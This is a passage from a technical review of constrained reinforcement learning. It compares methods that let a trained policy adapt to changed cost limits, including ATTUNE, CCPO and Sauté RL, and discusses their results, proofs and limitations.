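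Over ten runs, the buildings did about as well as with a central controller that saw everyone's consumption. Average consumption was 44.9 kWh in both cases, against a limit of 47.1, and the costs differed by less than 0.1%. The same two policies also controlled systems of up to 1,000 agents. The researchers prove that the disagreement between the multipliers is bounded, and it shrinks when the communication network is better connected or the agents exchange values more often. If consumption changes smoothly with the multiplier, this also bounds the constraint violation. The proof requires that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, so it doesn't cover cars in traffic.

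To test whether the multiplier input was necessary, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained 414 sets of policies, each with a different fixed pair of multipliers. Only seven sets met the grid limit without letting unmet demand grow. Good multipliers are therefore hard to guess, but ordinary Lagrangian training doesn't require guessing them because it adjusts them during training.

The researchers also ran the policies under limits of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of peak demand. The policies worked under the three looser limits, but under the 20% limit, unmet demand grew without end. The researchers changed the limit only between runs and left limits that vary over time to future work.

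### Adapting after deployment in a radio network

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) does test changes during operation. It simulates a mobile network with seven small cells and 100 users. One program switches cells off to save energy, and another moves users between cells to balance the load. The constraint applies to the share of users who have no coverage or receive less than 80% of the data rate they need. The operator limits the average of this share to 3%, 5% or 10%.

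The ATTUNE method gives the multiplier only to the energy-saving program. Once per simulated day, it compares the measured cost with the target and multiplies λ by exp(0.5 × relative error). During training, it samples targets uniformly between 2.5% and 13% and looks up each target's multiplier in a table, which it corrects as the policies learn.

This sampling scheme mattered. Across five training runs per method, ATTUNE's energy savings at each of the three limits were within about 0.3 percentage points of those from policies trained for that limit alone. Policies trained on a fixed range of multipliers from 0.4 to 15 saved about as much when they could reach the required service level, but only one of the five runs could reach it for the 10% limit. Widening the range to 0.1 to 50 mostly solved that problem but reduced energy savings by 7 to 9 percentage points.

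The researchers then compared ATTUNE with a fixed multiplier taken from the table, and with policies that receive the limit itself as an input. In one variant of the latter, a feedback rule corrects the limit given to the policy according to the measured cost. The table shows how often each method kept the average cost within half a percentage point of the target:

| Test | Multiplier, updated (ATTUNE) | Multiplier, fixed | Limit, fixed | Limit, corrected |
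|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs, three limits | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 50, 75 or 100 users | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Load balancer from another training run | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

All six of ATTUNE's misses with changing numbers of users were on the cautious side. With 75 users, it used the slack to save 40.7% of energy, compared with 34.8% for the fixed multiplier. However, a policy that tracks a target closely can still exceed it slightly. With a new load balancer, three of the 20 pairs exceeded the 5% limit by less than 0.1 percentage points. Lowering the target to 4.8% brought all 20 under 5%.

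With 125 users, the multiplier hit its upper bound and the cost reached 10.7%, more than twice the limit. No policy could have met the limit, because even keeping every cell on would have exceeded it. A simple rule that stops switching cells off when traffic is heavy did better, at 9.2%. Ko and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier stuck at its bound, together with a persistent error, as a sign that the policy may need retraining.

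The policies adapted slowly. In a run with successive changes, they took a median of 11 simulated days to get back within tolerance after a new load balancer, and 18 to 19 days after a change in load or a return to a looser limit, including a ten-day measuring window. When changes came every 20 days instead of every 40, only two of the five trained policies were back on target by the end of the 20-day period that followed a drop in load.

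Most of ATTUNE's advantage seems to come from the feedback. Using measurements to correct the limit input worked nearly as well as updating the multiplier, although the multiplier version saved about half a percentage point more energy at equal cost and coped better with overload. Without feedback, the limit was the slightly better input, and an operator can set it directly without searching for the right multiplier.

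## Giving the policy the limit as an input

A more direct design gives the policy the limit itself, since an operator can specify a limit without knowing which multiplier will enforce it. The policy π(a | s, d) takes the state s and the limit d and returns a probability for each action a. The operator can tighten the constraint by entering a smaller d, without changing the network's weights. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) describes policies that take a budget as an input and also choose the budget for the next step.

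The operator enters the limit once, and it is not adjusted in response to measured cost the way an updated multiplier is. If the operator enters 30 and the policy's cost averages 40, nothing in this design corrects the error. The policy must therefore have learned the right behaviour for every limit in advance, including limits that never came up in training.

### Appending the limit to the state

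The simplest version appends the limit d to the state and trains the policy with an ordinary Lagrangian method at a few limits, such as 20, 40 and 60. The critics, which predict future reward and cost, then have data only for those limits. They still produce predictions at d = 30, but there is no data from that limit to correct them. The policy is not trained at 30 either, so its behaviour there depends on how its network interpolates between the training limits.

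The network may also learn to ignore the limit, which is one input among many and takes only three values. Yao and colleagues tested this design and found that on complex robots its results varied widely, even at the limits used in training. They think the policy had too few examples to tell the limits apart.

Drawing a new limit for every episode would fill the gaps between training limits, but it leaves fewer episodes for each limit. With 1,000 episodes, training on three limits gives about 333 episodes per limit, while drawing from the 51 whole-number limits from 20 to 70 gives about 20. A Lagrangian method needs a reliable estimate of average cost at each limit to set the multiplier, and 20 episodes may not provide one.

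### Critics that separate the limit from the situation

Constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO), the method of Yao and colleagues, keeps the number of training limits small and tries to predict what would happen at the others. One agent per training limit collects data. CCPO then learns critics of this form:

Q(s, a | d) = ψ₁(s, a) z₁(d) + ψ₂(s, a) z₂(d) + … + ψ_M(s, a) z_M(d)

Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy for limit d. In a separate critic, Q is the expected future cost instead. The features ψ describe the situation and don't depend on the limit, while the features z depend only on the limit.

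Suppose an episode consists of two successive choices between "fast" (reward 10, cost 4) and "slow" (reward 4, cost 0), and d limits the average total cost. For limits up to 8, one optimal policy chooses fast with probability d/8 each time, so the second choice brings an average reward of 4 + 0.75d. The expected total reward is therefore 14 + 0.75d if the agent goes fast first and 8 + 0.75d if it goes slow first. Both expressions have the factored form, with z(d) = (1, d), ψ = (14, 0.75) for fast and ψ = (8, 0.75) for slow. Data from two limits determine these numbers, and the formula then gives the correct value at every other limit up to 8.

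In a realistic task, neural networks have to learn both sets of features. But data from all the training limits help train ψ, and z is a function of a single number, so it is easier to interpolate than a whole critic.

### Finding good actions for any limit

CCPO trains the policy by alternating between two steps adapted from constrained variational policy optimization, a method for a single limit. That method treats reinforcement learning as inference, where the goal is to find which actions, among those that satisfy the constraint, an agent most likely took, assuming it went on to earn a high reward.

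The first step finds the best distribution over actions for a given limit. This distribution, q, maximises expected reward subject to two conditions: the expected cost stays within d, and q stays within a distance κ of the current policy. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution has a closed form:

q(a | s, d) ∝ π(a | s, d) exp( (Q_r − λQ_c) / τ )

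Q_r and Q_c are the reward and cost critics at limit d. The exponential makes an action more likely if its reward outweighs its cost at price λ, and a lower temperature τ sharpens the preference. To find λ and τ, CCPO minimises

g(λ, τ) = λd + τκ + τ E[ log E_π exp( (Q_r − λQ_c) / τ ) ]

This function is convex, so any minimum the solver finds is the global one. There are only two unknowns for each limit, however large the policy network is.

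The temperature also gives each limit its own multiplier and its own mixture of actions. Without it, in the example with a single fast/slow choice, λ = 1.5 was best for every limit because the two actions tied at that value. If the current policy goes fast half the time and τ is fixed at 1, the odds of fast against slow become exp(6 − 4λ). A multiplier of 1.77 then gives fast a probability of 0.25, which meets a limit of 1. For limits of 2 and 3, the multipliers are 1.5 and 1.23, and the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.75.

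In the second step, CCPO fits one policy network to the distributions for all the sampled limits. It adjusts the network so that π(a | s, d) assigns high probability to actions drawn from q(a | s, d), averaged over states and limits. This is supervised learning, with an added constraint that keeps the policy from changing too much at any limit in a single update.

The first step needs only the critics' predictions, so the sampled limits can include 30 or 35, even though no agent collected data there. The policy is therefore trained at the limits in between, unlike in the appended version, but that training is only as good as the critics. The method also takes more computation, and Yao and colleagues name the repeated convex optimisation as its main limitation compared with primal-dual training.

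### The violation bound and its assumptions

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed the limit, for any limit in the target range:

C(π_d) − d ≤ u · B(p) · σ · K · √M / N^β(p)

Here N is the number of training limits, M is the number of features, and K is an upper bound on the size of the features ψ. The proof assumes that each feature z(d) is a polynomial of degree p in d, plus an error with standard deviation σ. B and β depend on p. The bound holds at a chosen confidence level, which determines u (1.96 for 95%). Adding training limits lowers the bound, and does so faster when β is larger.

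For a finite set of limits, the factored form always holds if M is at least the number of limits, since each limit can have its own feature. But the bound grows with M, so it matters whether a few features are enough. Yao and colleagues defend the assumption of a factored form by pointing to successor features, a technique for reusing value estimates when the reward changes. With successor features, the factored form follows for a fixed policy if the reward is a weighted sum of features. In CCPO, the reward and cost stay the same and the policy changes with the limit, so the same derivation doesn't apply.

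The polynomial assumption is more doubtful. In the example with two choices, the agent always goes fast once the limit exceeds 8, because the limit no longer restricts it. The values rise with d up to 8 and then stay flat, and no polynomial reproduces that corner exactly. If the training limits were 2, 6 and 10, a quadratic through the three points would put the expected cost of going fast first at about 7.6 when the limit is 8. The true cost is 8, so the quadratic underestimates it, which is the unsafe direction. Corners like this are normal in CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, where the best achievable reward is a piecewise linear function of the limit. The proof treats such errors as random noise with mean zero, but a corner produces the same error every time. Three training limits also cannot determine a polynomial of higher degree than a quadratic.

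The proof also requires evenly spaced training limits, which are easy to arrange but may not be the best choice if behaviour changes more between limits of 10 and 20 than between 50 and 60. The bound can't be small where a limit is infeasible, because every policy exceeds that limit.

σ depends on the critics of the optimal policy, which are unknown, so an operator can't calculate the bound before deployment. The bound supports the claim that training on more limits should help, but experiments are needed to measure how much a given policy will exceed a new limit.

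### Results at limits from 10 to 70

Yao and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated ball, car, drone and four-legged ant. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving around a circle that extends beyond the safe region. In the Run tasks, it earns reward for speed between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed threshold. The researchers trained all methods at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them at limits from 10 to 70 in steps of 5, with five training runs per method and 50 episodes per run.

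The two appending baselines used soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), both standard algorithms that reuse stored experience. The other two baselines were the blends of separately trained policies described earlier in connection with retraining. The table gives the average violation, with the average reward in brackets:

| Task | CCPO | Appended, SAC | Appended, DDPG | Blended, PPO | Blended, TRPO |
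|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 (711) | 5.32 (774) | 2.81 (763) | 3.11 (638) | 4.50 (699) |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 (406) | 12.18 (332) | 14.48 (449) | 9.09 (440) | 7.84 (461) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 (631) | 13.24 (694) | 19.62 (735) | 0.45 (393) | 6.55 (381) |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 (459) | 8.66 (356) | 11.33 (245) | 9.46 (399) | 47.97 (462) |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 (661) | 8.47 (616) | 23.69 (595) | 5.16 (636) | 0.22 (630) |

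CCPO violated the limit less than both baselines that append the limit to the policy's input on every task. On Drone-Circle, the baselines earned more reward than CCPO but exceeded the limit by 13 and 20 units on average. On Drone-Run and Ant-Run, they earned less reward than CCPO and violated the limit more.

The comparison with blending is less one-sided. On Ant-Run, the blended TRPO policies exceeded the limit by 0.22 on average and CCPO by 3.13. At the limits not used in training, the figures were 0.03 and 3.25. The blended policies earned about 5% less reward. Yao and colleagues rank methods by safety first and consider reward only when both methods satisfy the constraint, so blending ranks higher on this task by their rule. But their discussion lists Ant-Run among the tasks that blending can hardly handle.

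On Drone-Circle, the blended PPO policies were nearly as safe as CCPO, largely because they were cautious, and they earned 38% less reward. CCPO's rewards were competitive on most tasks, and Yao and colleagues report that its performance changed smoothly with the limit. This suggests that CCPO did not keep violations low just by ignoring the limit and always driving slowly. The evidence is weakest on Car-Circle, where CCPO earned 12% less reward than the blended TRPO policies.

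Blending has to extrapolate for limits outside the trained range. At a limit of 10, it takes 1.5 times the output of the policy trained for 20 and subtracts half the output of the policy trained for 40. The result is not guaranteed to be a sensible action for a drone. Training six policies instead of three lowered the TRPO blends' average violation over four tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, but raised their violation on Car-Circle from 7.8 to 11.9. CCPO's average violation was 0.7 with three training limits. The claim that CCPO needs at most half as many training limits is based on this four-task comparison, which leaves out Ant-Run, the task on which blending did better.

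The published averages for CCPO are also slightly inconsistent. On Drone-Circle, its average violation is 0.47 at the ten limits not used in training and 0.32 across all thirteen limits. Violations are never negative, so the overall average should be at least 0.36. Two other tasks show a similar discrepancy. It is too small to affect the comparison with the appending baselines, but it may mean that the two averages don't cover exactly the limits described.

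### Which part of CCPO matters

Yao and colleagues removed each component in turn. These are the average violations, again with rewards in brackets:

| Task | Full CCPO | Without factored critics | Without the two-step policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 (711) | 0.60 (675) | 1.44 (641) |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 (406) | 6.42 (370) | 1.66 (387) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 (631) | 8.67 (426) | 2.36 (521) |
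| Drone-Run | 0.23 (459) | 3.28 (418) | 0.81 (387) |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 (661) | 10.66 (429) | 3.51 (466) |

The factored critics account for most of the safety improvement. Without them, violation rose sharply on every task except Ball-Circle. Without the two-step policy training, violation rose much less, but the ant's reward fell by almost a third. This fits the explanation that appending fails mainly because it is hard to estimate values at limits with no data, and that better policy training can't make up for poor estimates.

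### Tests and extensions since 2023

Yao and colleagues presented CCPO at NeurIPS 2023 as, to their knowledge, the first method trained by interaction that adapts to unseen limits without retraining while remaining safe. Independent tests of that claim are scarce. Much of the later work on limit-conditioned policies learns from recorded data. Examples include *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) and *CORMA* (2026), which handles combinations of several limits.

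In the radio-network study by Ko and colleagues, policies that took the limit as an input often missed the target, even with the programs they had trained with, until a feedback rule corrected that input. This is indirect evidence about CCPO, which the study did not test. CCPO's policy accepts any limit as input, so it could use the same correction, but Yao and colleagues did not test that.

Other researchers have looked for parts of a trained agent that stay valid when the constraint changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) also factors the value function, but to handle changes in the cost function, such as moving obstacles. A single weight matrix separates the dynamics from the rewards and costs. When the costs change, supervised learning updates this matrix without adapting the whole network. The agent still needs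 some retraining, but the method handles changes that can't be described by a new value of d.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reuses a model that predicts how many steps away the agent is from incurring a cost. That distance means the same thing under any limit, so the researchers trained the model on a button-pressing task, froze it, and transferred it to a navigation task with several limits. Constrained policy optimization learned faster with the frozen model than without it, but the policy still had to continue training at each limit.

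### The objection to positive limits

A policy that accepts many limits is useful only if more than one limit makes sense. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that for serious hazards the only sensible limit is zero. If a unit of cost represents a robot colliding with a person, no collisions are acceptable. In their view, setting a positive limit such as 25, a common value in Safety-Gymnasium, confuses the problem statement with a tuning parameter of the algorithm.

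How researchers choose benchmark limits lends this some support. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets a separate limit for each task according to its difficulty, so that the constraint is neither too loose nor too tight for a useful comparison. With a uniform limit of 20, every method's reward fell to near zero on two of the tasks. Limits that researchers choose to tell algorithms apart are weak evidence of how much risk anyone would accept.

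Wagner and colleagues also trained ten existing methods with a limit of 0 and again with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the looser limit made the policies much less safe without substantially raising their reward. On the harder tasks, it raised reward modestly and clearly reduced safety. The tradeoff was more even in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on visual input, where PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward as the limit became looser.

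When the limit is zero, the multiplier's update can raise λ but never lower it, because cost is never negative. A small initial multiplier may permit unsafe behaviour for a long time, and one that starts or grows too large makes the policy permanently cautious. Wagner and colleagues therefore avoid a multiplier. At each update, their method estimates the largest reduction in cost possible without moving the policy too far. It requires a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For finite problems with exact updates, they prove that this method converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the best reward possible at that cost.

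The method came close to zero cost only on some tasks. On three of the seven tasks, at least 98% of episodes had no unsafe step. On the two tasks in which a robot travels to goals among many hazards, only 68% and 66% of episodes had no unsafe step, and the average cost was 18, above the limit of 15 that Wagner and colleagues criticise. Constrained policy optimization reached 86% and 82% on the same two tasks, but its average reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their method with safeguards at deployment. Even a method designed for state-wise safety may allow some cost. Zhang and colleagues, for example, relax their strict constraint to allow a predicted future cost of 0.1 so that the policy does not become too conservative.

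The case for positive limits is strongest where cost measures something that accumulates. Wagner and colleagues accept this for wear and resource use, giving the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. Exposure to noise or radiation is similar, since half as much is better than the full amount. In these cases, the limit can come from a battery's capacity, a maintenance schedule or a regulation, and it can change, for instance when the battery is only half charged. A policy that takes the limit as an input suits such cases well. Wagner and colleagues' method doesn't cover them because it doesn't directly support arbitrary positive limits.

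Collisions are harder to settle. A small positive limit can express a definite risk rather than an arbitrary allowance, since a limit of 0.01 unsafe steps caps the chance of any unsafe step at 1%. Someone approving a vehicle may find that more useful than a target of zero that no tested method reaches. But small limits are hard to train for. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization with a limit of 0.5 in six simple environments, three times each. In four environments, neither method converged within a million steps. In the other two, constrained policy optimization slowly got roughly within the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian again failed to converge. These methods had only one limit to learn, while a policy that takes the limit as an input has to learn many. The CCPO experiments don't show whether such a policy would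 still work if an operator set the limit close to zero, because the strictest limit they tested was 10.

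## Giving the policy the remaining budget as an input

A policy that receives only the limit has no information about how much of it the agent has already used. Halfway through a trip with a limit of 20, the vehicle may have 18 units left or only 2, and the policy acts the same way in both cases if the traffic looks the same. It can keep the average cost within 20, but it can't drive more cautiously because a trip has already incurred a high cost. The remaining budget, which is the limit minus the cost incurred so far, supplies this information and also makes it possible to change the limit during a trip.

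### Tracking what is left

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this idea into a general method, whose name stands for "safety augmented". They add a variable z to the state. It starts at the limit d, and a fixed rule updates it after each cost cₜ:

z₀ = d and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

With γ = 1, z is the remaining budget, and Sootla and colleagues use this setting in all their experiments with the method. Dividing by γᵗ matters only when γ < 1, which makes later costs count for less. After t steps, the discounted budget left is d − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹cₜ₋₁), and the division converts it into units of cost at the current step. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 20, a vehicle that incurs no cost for 100 steps has z = 20 / 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55.

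Since cost is never negative, z cannot recover once it falls below zero. The total cost therefore stays within the limit exactly when z is at least zero at every step. Sootla and colleagues use this to build the constraint into the reward:

r̃(s, z, a) = r(s, a) if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0

The designer chooses n, a large penalty. (The original paper minimises a task cost and replaces it with n, which amounts to the same thing.)

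The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no separate constraint. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. The equation requires the state to contain everything relevant to the future. Under an almost-sure limit, the original state doesn't, because two vehicles at the same junction with 18 and 2 units left may need to take different routes. Adding z puts them in different states, and the equation holds again:

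V(s, z) = max over a of ( r̃(s, z, a) + γᵣ E[ V(s′, z′) ] )

Here s′ and z′ are the next values of s and z, and γᵣ is the discount factor for reward, which may differ from the one for cost. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for any finite n, this equation holds and some optimal policy depends only on s and z. They assume bounded costs, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transitions that change continuously with the state and action.

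The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged. A short piece of code tracks z, appends it to the observation and replaces the reward when z turns negative. Sootla and colleagues combined the method with three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two that learn a model of the environment.

### Why a finite penalty is not enough

With a finite penalty, the agent may still accept a small risk of exceeding the limit. Suppose a shortcut gains 5 units of reward and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the remaining budget. If the total penalty for exceeding it is n, the expected penalty is n/10,000, and the shortcut is worthwhile whenever n is below 50,000. Applying the penalty at every remaining step raises n, but for any finite n, some risks are small enough to be worth taking.

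Only an infinite penalty rules out every such gamble. Sootla and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal when the penalty n is infinite, and that avoids the penalty, also solves the almost-sure problem. As n grows, the optimal values for finite n converge to those for infinite n. They caution that in some settings a policy trained with a large n may still approximate the almost-sure solution poorly. The guarantee also applies to optimal policies, and a neural network is only approximately optimal.

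A very large n also causes problems in training. On a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test episodes that exceeded the limit. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again, although the differences were small. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since n was then far larger than the ordinary task cost, which was between 0 and 1 at each step. A designer therefore cannot approach the theoretical guarantee just by raising n.

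### Expected limits and almost-sure limits

In theory, a policy often doesn't need the remaining budget as an input when the limit on expected cost is fixed. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, cite a theorem from Altman's book that covers finite CMDPs. It shows that a policy that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, can match the average reward and cost of any policy that remembers the whole history.

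A small example shows that the best policy may need to keep count of past damage when the limit is almost-sure. An agent can go left, which gives one unit of reward and one unit of damage and leaves it where it was, or go right, which ends the episode. If the limit is 5 units of damage in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy that does not keep count must use the same probability of going left each time. Any probability above zero can produce six lefts in a row, so its only safe choice is to go right immediately and earn nothing.

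If the limit of 5 applies to average damage, going left with probability 5/6 is optimal and earns an average reward of 5, the same as the policy that counts. But the chance of six or more lefts in an episode is (5/6)⁶, so about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, whereas none do under the counting policy.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, argue that the remaining budget is often crucial for limits that apply in expectation as well. They give the example of a robot that must cross a hazardous area where two acceptable paths intersect. A robot that switches paths at the intersection may exceed the limit, so it needs to know which path it came by. Altman's theorem implies that, in a finite problem, a randomised policy could achieve the same averages without that knowledge.

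The experiments by Sootla and colleagues give better evidence that the extra input, z, helps training. On a pendulum swing-up task, PPO-Lagrangian had trouble converging with its default settings, but with z as an input it hardly ever exceeded the limit on average cost. On a task in which a robot has to go round a large hazard, z also made training with a PID-controlled multiplier more stable and the resulting policies safer. Both comparisons used only three runs, and they concede that tuning could improve plain PPO-Lagrangian. They suggest that z helps when costs are rare because it indicates throughout the episode how close the agent is to a violation.

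### Tests at fixed and new limits

In the original Sauté experiments, Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and evaluated the policies on 100 episodes. On the pendulum swing-up task with a limit of 30, none of the three Sauté variants exceeded the limit in any test episode, while the Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization exceeded it in some. Sootla and colleagues describe the Sauté policies as safe with probability one, but 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

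In the double pendulum experiment, average cost concealed unsafe behavior even though the environment is deterministic. The Lagrangian policy and constrained policy optimization kept average cost within the limit, but only because low costs from some starting positions offset costs above the limit from others. Sauté applied the same limit to every starting position and had the best overall performance.

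Sauté's results were less consistent in Safety Gym, where the robots have dozens of observations. A few episodes still exceeded the limit. Most episodes earned about as much reward as with the Lagrangian method, but in a few the robot gave up most of the reward, apparently to stay safe, which lowered the average. The Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimization earned more on average but regularly exceeded the limit.

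The operator can change the limit after training by changing only the starting value of z. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a limit of 60 and ran them with limits of 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those limits, although a few episodes exceeded the limit. This partial success makes sense because z falls as cost accumulates, so a policy that starts with 60 units also learns what to do with 40 left. But it seldom has 40 units left at the start of an episode, and it never has 80.

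Policies trained with a limit drawn at random between 5 and 100 for each episode met the limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than the policies trained only at 60. Both test limits are well inside the training range, so the comparison doesn't measure how the policy would do with a limit of 5, where a single mistake could use up the whole budget.

Sootla and colleagues divide the remaining budget z by the limit so that it starts at 1, which suits neural networks. But a policy used with several limits needs the same divisor for all of them. If the code divided by the current limit, episodes with limits of 5 and 100 would both start at 1, and the policy's input wouldn't indicate which limit applied.

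Removing z while keeping the penalty made the double-pendulum policy much more cautious. Its safety cost fell far below the limit of 40 and its task performance dropped sharply, because it had no information about how much of the budget remained. Removing the penalty while keeping z gave about the same result as training with no constraint. On the pendulum swing-up task, removing z made little difference. Every episode of that task started from nearly the same position, so the budget ran down in nearly the same way each time, and z added little information to the rest of the state. A test of this input therefore needs varied starting conditions or varied limits.

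Sootla and colleagues list several limitations of Sauté. They tested only one constraint at a time, and each further constraint would add another variable to the state. With the larger state, Sauté may need more training data than a Lagrangian method. It also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

### Raising the budget during training

In the second paper, Sootla and colleagues address that last limitation with Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and raises it step by step to the intended limit. They had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller spikes in cost early in training, perhaps because the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

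A fixed schedule cannot respond if the policy starts violating the constraint, so researchers tried two ways of adjusting the budget. In the first, the designer supplies a schedule of budgets, and a proportional-integral controller moves the actual budget up or down according to the gap between the scheduled budget and the observed cost. In the second, a simple learning algorithm moves up or down a list of budgets, or stays at the current one. It receives a reward for lowering the budget after a violation and for raising it when cost is well below the budget.

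On the pendulum swing-up task with an almost-sure limit, both versions greatly reduced the number of training episodes that exceeded the limit. The controller did better, but it had the advantage of a schedule chosen in advance. In Safety Gym, with a limit on average cost, a simple schedule of 10, 15, 20 and 25 generally led to lower cost during training than a PID-controlled multiplier alone, with about the same reward.

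Neither version removed the initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable for an agent that starts without knowledge of its environment. Simmer also needs more data because it effectively trains a series of policies. On the pendulum task with an average limit, adding z to the state alone prevented almost all violations, so adjusting the budget was unnecessary.

Simmer raises the limit during training, whereas the ADRC method of Zhang and colleagues starts at the policy's current cost and tightens the limit. The two groups used different tasks and algorithms, so their results do not show which direction is better. Simmer has the advantage that z is an input, so the policy can reuse what it learned with little budget left when it reaches the same z later in an episode with a higher limit.

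### Changing the limit during an episode

All these tests change the limit between episodes. To change it during an episode with γ = 1, the operator adds the difference between the new and old limits to z. (With discounting, the difference has to be divided by γᵗ first.)

Suppose the vehicle has used 12 of its 20 units, so the remaining budget z is 8. If the limit rises to 25, z becomes 13. If the limit falls to 15, z becomes 3, and the policy can respond at the next step. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input would respond only after exceeding the new limit for some time. But if the limit falls to 10, z becomes −2, and no action can bring the vehicle back within the limit.

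Sauté also gives the vehicle no incentive to limit further damage in this situation, because once z is negative, every action brings the same penalty, whether the vehicle exceeds the limit by 2 or by 50. The operator could enter 0 instead of −2 to make the policy avoid any further cost. This should work if training covered enough situations with an empty budget, but Sootla and colleagues did not test it.

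The operator also has to decide whether cost already incurred counts toward the new limit. The calculation above assumes that it does. If the limit of 10 applies only to the rest of the trip, the vehicle has 10 units left, which is more than the 8 it had before the change. An operator who wants to tighten the constraint under this rule should set the remaining budget to the smaller of the new limit and the amount that was left before the change.

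This choice can change the best action even before the limit changes. Take an episode of two steps with an almost-sure limit of 4. Going fast costs 4, so the vehicle can do it only once. It gains 5 units of reward at the first step or 6 at the second. If the limit cannot change, the vehicle should wait. Now suppose that between the two steps the limit falls to 0 with probability one half:

| Possible change | Value of going fast now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
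|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | Wait |
| Cut that counts earlier cost | Not allowed | 3 | Wait |
| Cut that counts only later cost | 5 | 3 | Go now |

Waiting is worth half of 6, because the vehicle can go fast at the second step only if the limit stays at 4. If cost from before the cut counts toward the new limit, going fast at the first step breaks that limit half the time, which an almost-sure constraint forbids. If only later cost counts, the vehicle can safely use its budget before the cut. When the probability of a cut is p, waiting is worth 6(1 − p), so if only later cost counts, the vehicle should go fast at the first step whenever p is above 1/6.

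A policy trained only on fixed limits would wait in all three cases. In the last one, it would earn 3 when it could have earned 5. If we swap the rewards, making going fast worth 6 now and 5 later, the same policy would go fast now. Under the rule that counts earlier cost, it would then violate the constraint in half of all episodes, even though z was correct at every step. The policy therefore needs information about how the limit may change, as well as the remaining budget, as input.

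One way to teach it is to include such changes in training. The policy then needs the current limit as an input alongside z, because a cut to 10 takes away 10 units if the limit was 20 and nothing if it was already 10. If the probability of a change depends only on the current state and limit, the expanded problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so training can use the same algorithms. However, the policy will be prepared only for the kinds of change the designer included.

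Almost-sure constraints become very restrictive when a lowered limit also counts cost incurred before the cut. The agent can never let its total cost exceed the lowest limit that might still come into force, however unlikely that limit is. A one-in-a-million chance of a cut to zero restricts the agent as much as a one-in-two chance. An operator who wants the agent to use its budget therefore has to apply the new limit only to cost incurred after the cut, or accept a small probability of violation.

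### How much budget the agent needs

A positive remaining budget can also be too small. Castellano and colleagues calculate the smallest budget with which an agent can take an action and still be certain of staying within the limit. They assume that each step brings either one unit of damage or none. For action a in state s, the minimal budget k* satisfies:

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

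The damage term is 1 if the transition to s′ can cause damage, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over every next state with nonzero probability, and the minimum corresponds to the agent acting as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose a vehicle at a junction can take a short or a long route. The short route is usually clear, but 1% of the time it leads to a crowded street where even the safest driving causes 3 units of damage. The long route always causes 1 unit. The minimal budgets are therefore 3 for the short route and 1 for the long one. With 2 units of budget left, the vehicle must take the long route, even though the short one causes 0.03 units of damage on average. With no budget left, neither route guarantees compliance.

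These minimal budgets do not depend on the limit, so they still apply when it changes. If the vehicle at the junction has 4 units left, the limit can be cut by up to 3 and the vehicle can still be certain to comply by taking the long route. After a larger cut, no policy can guarantee compliance. An operator with a table of minimal budgets could check whether a cut is too large before making it, or delay the cut until the vehicle reaches a state that needs less budget.

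To compute the table, Castellano and colleagues start with zero for every state and action and apply the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. They prove that this converges to the correct values. It requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so it can take much less data than learning the best policy. To find every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is

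N ≥ (1/μ) log( 2|S|²|A| / δ )

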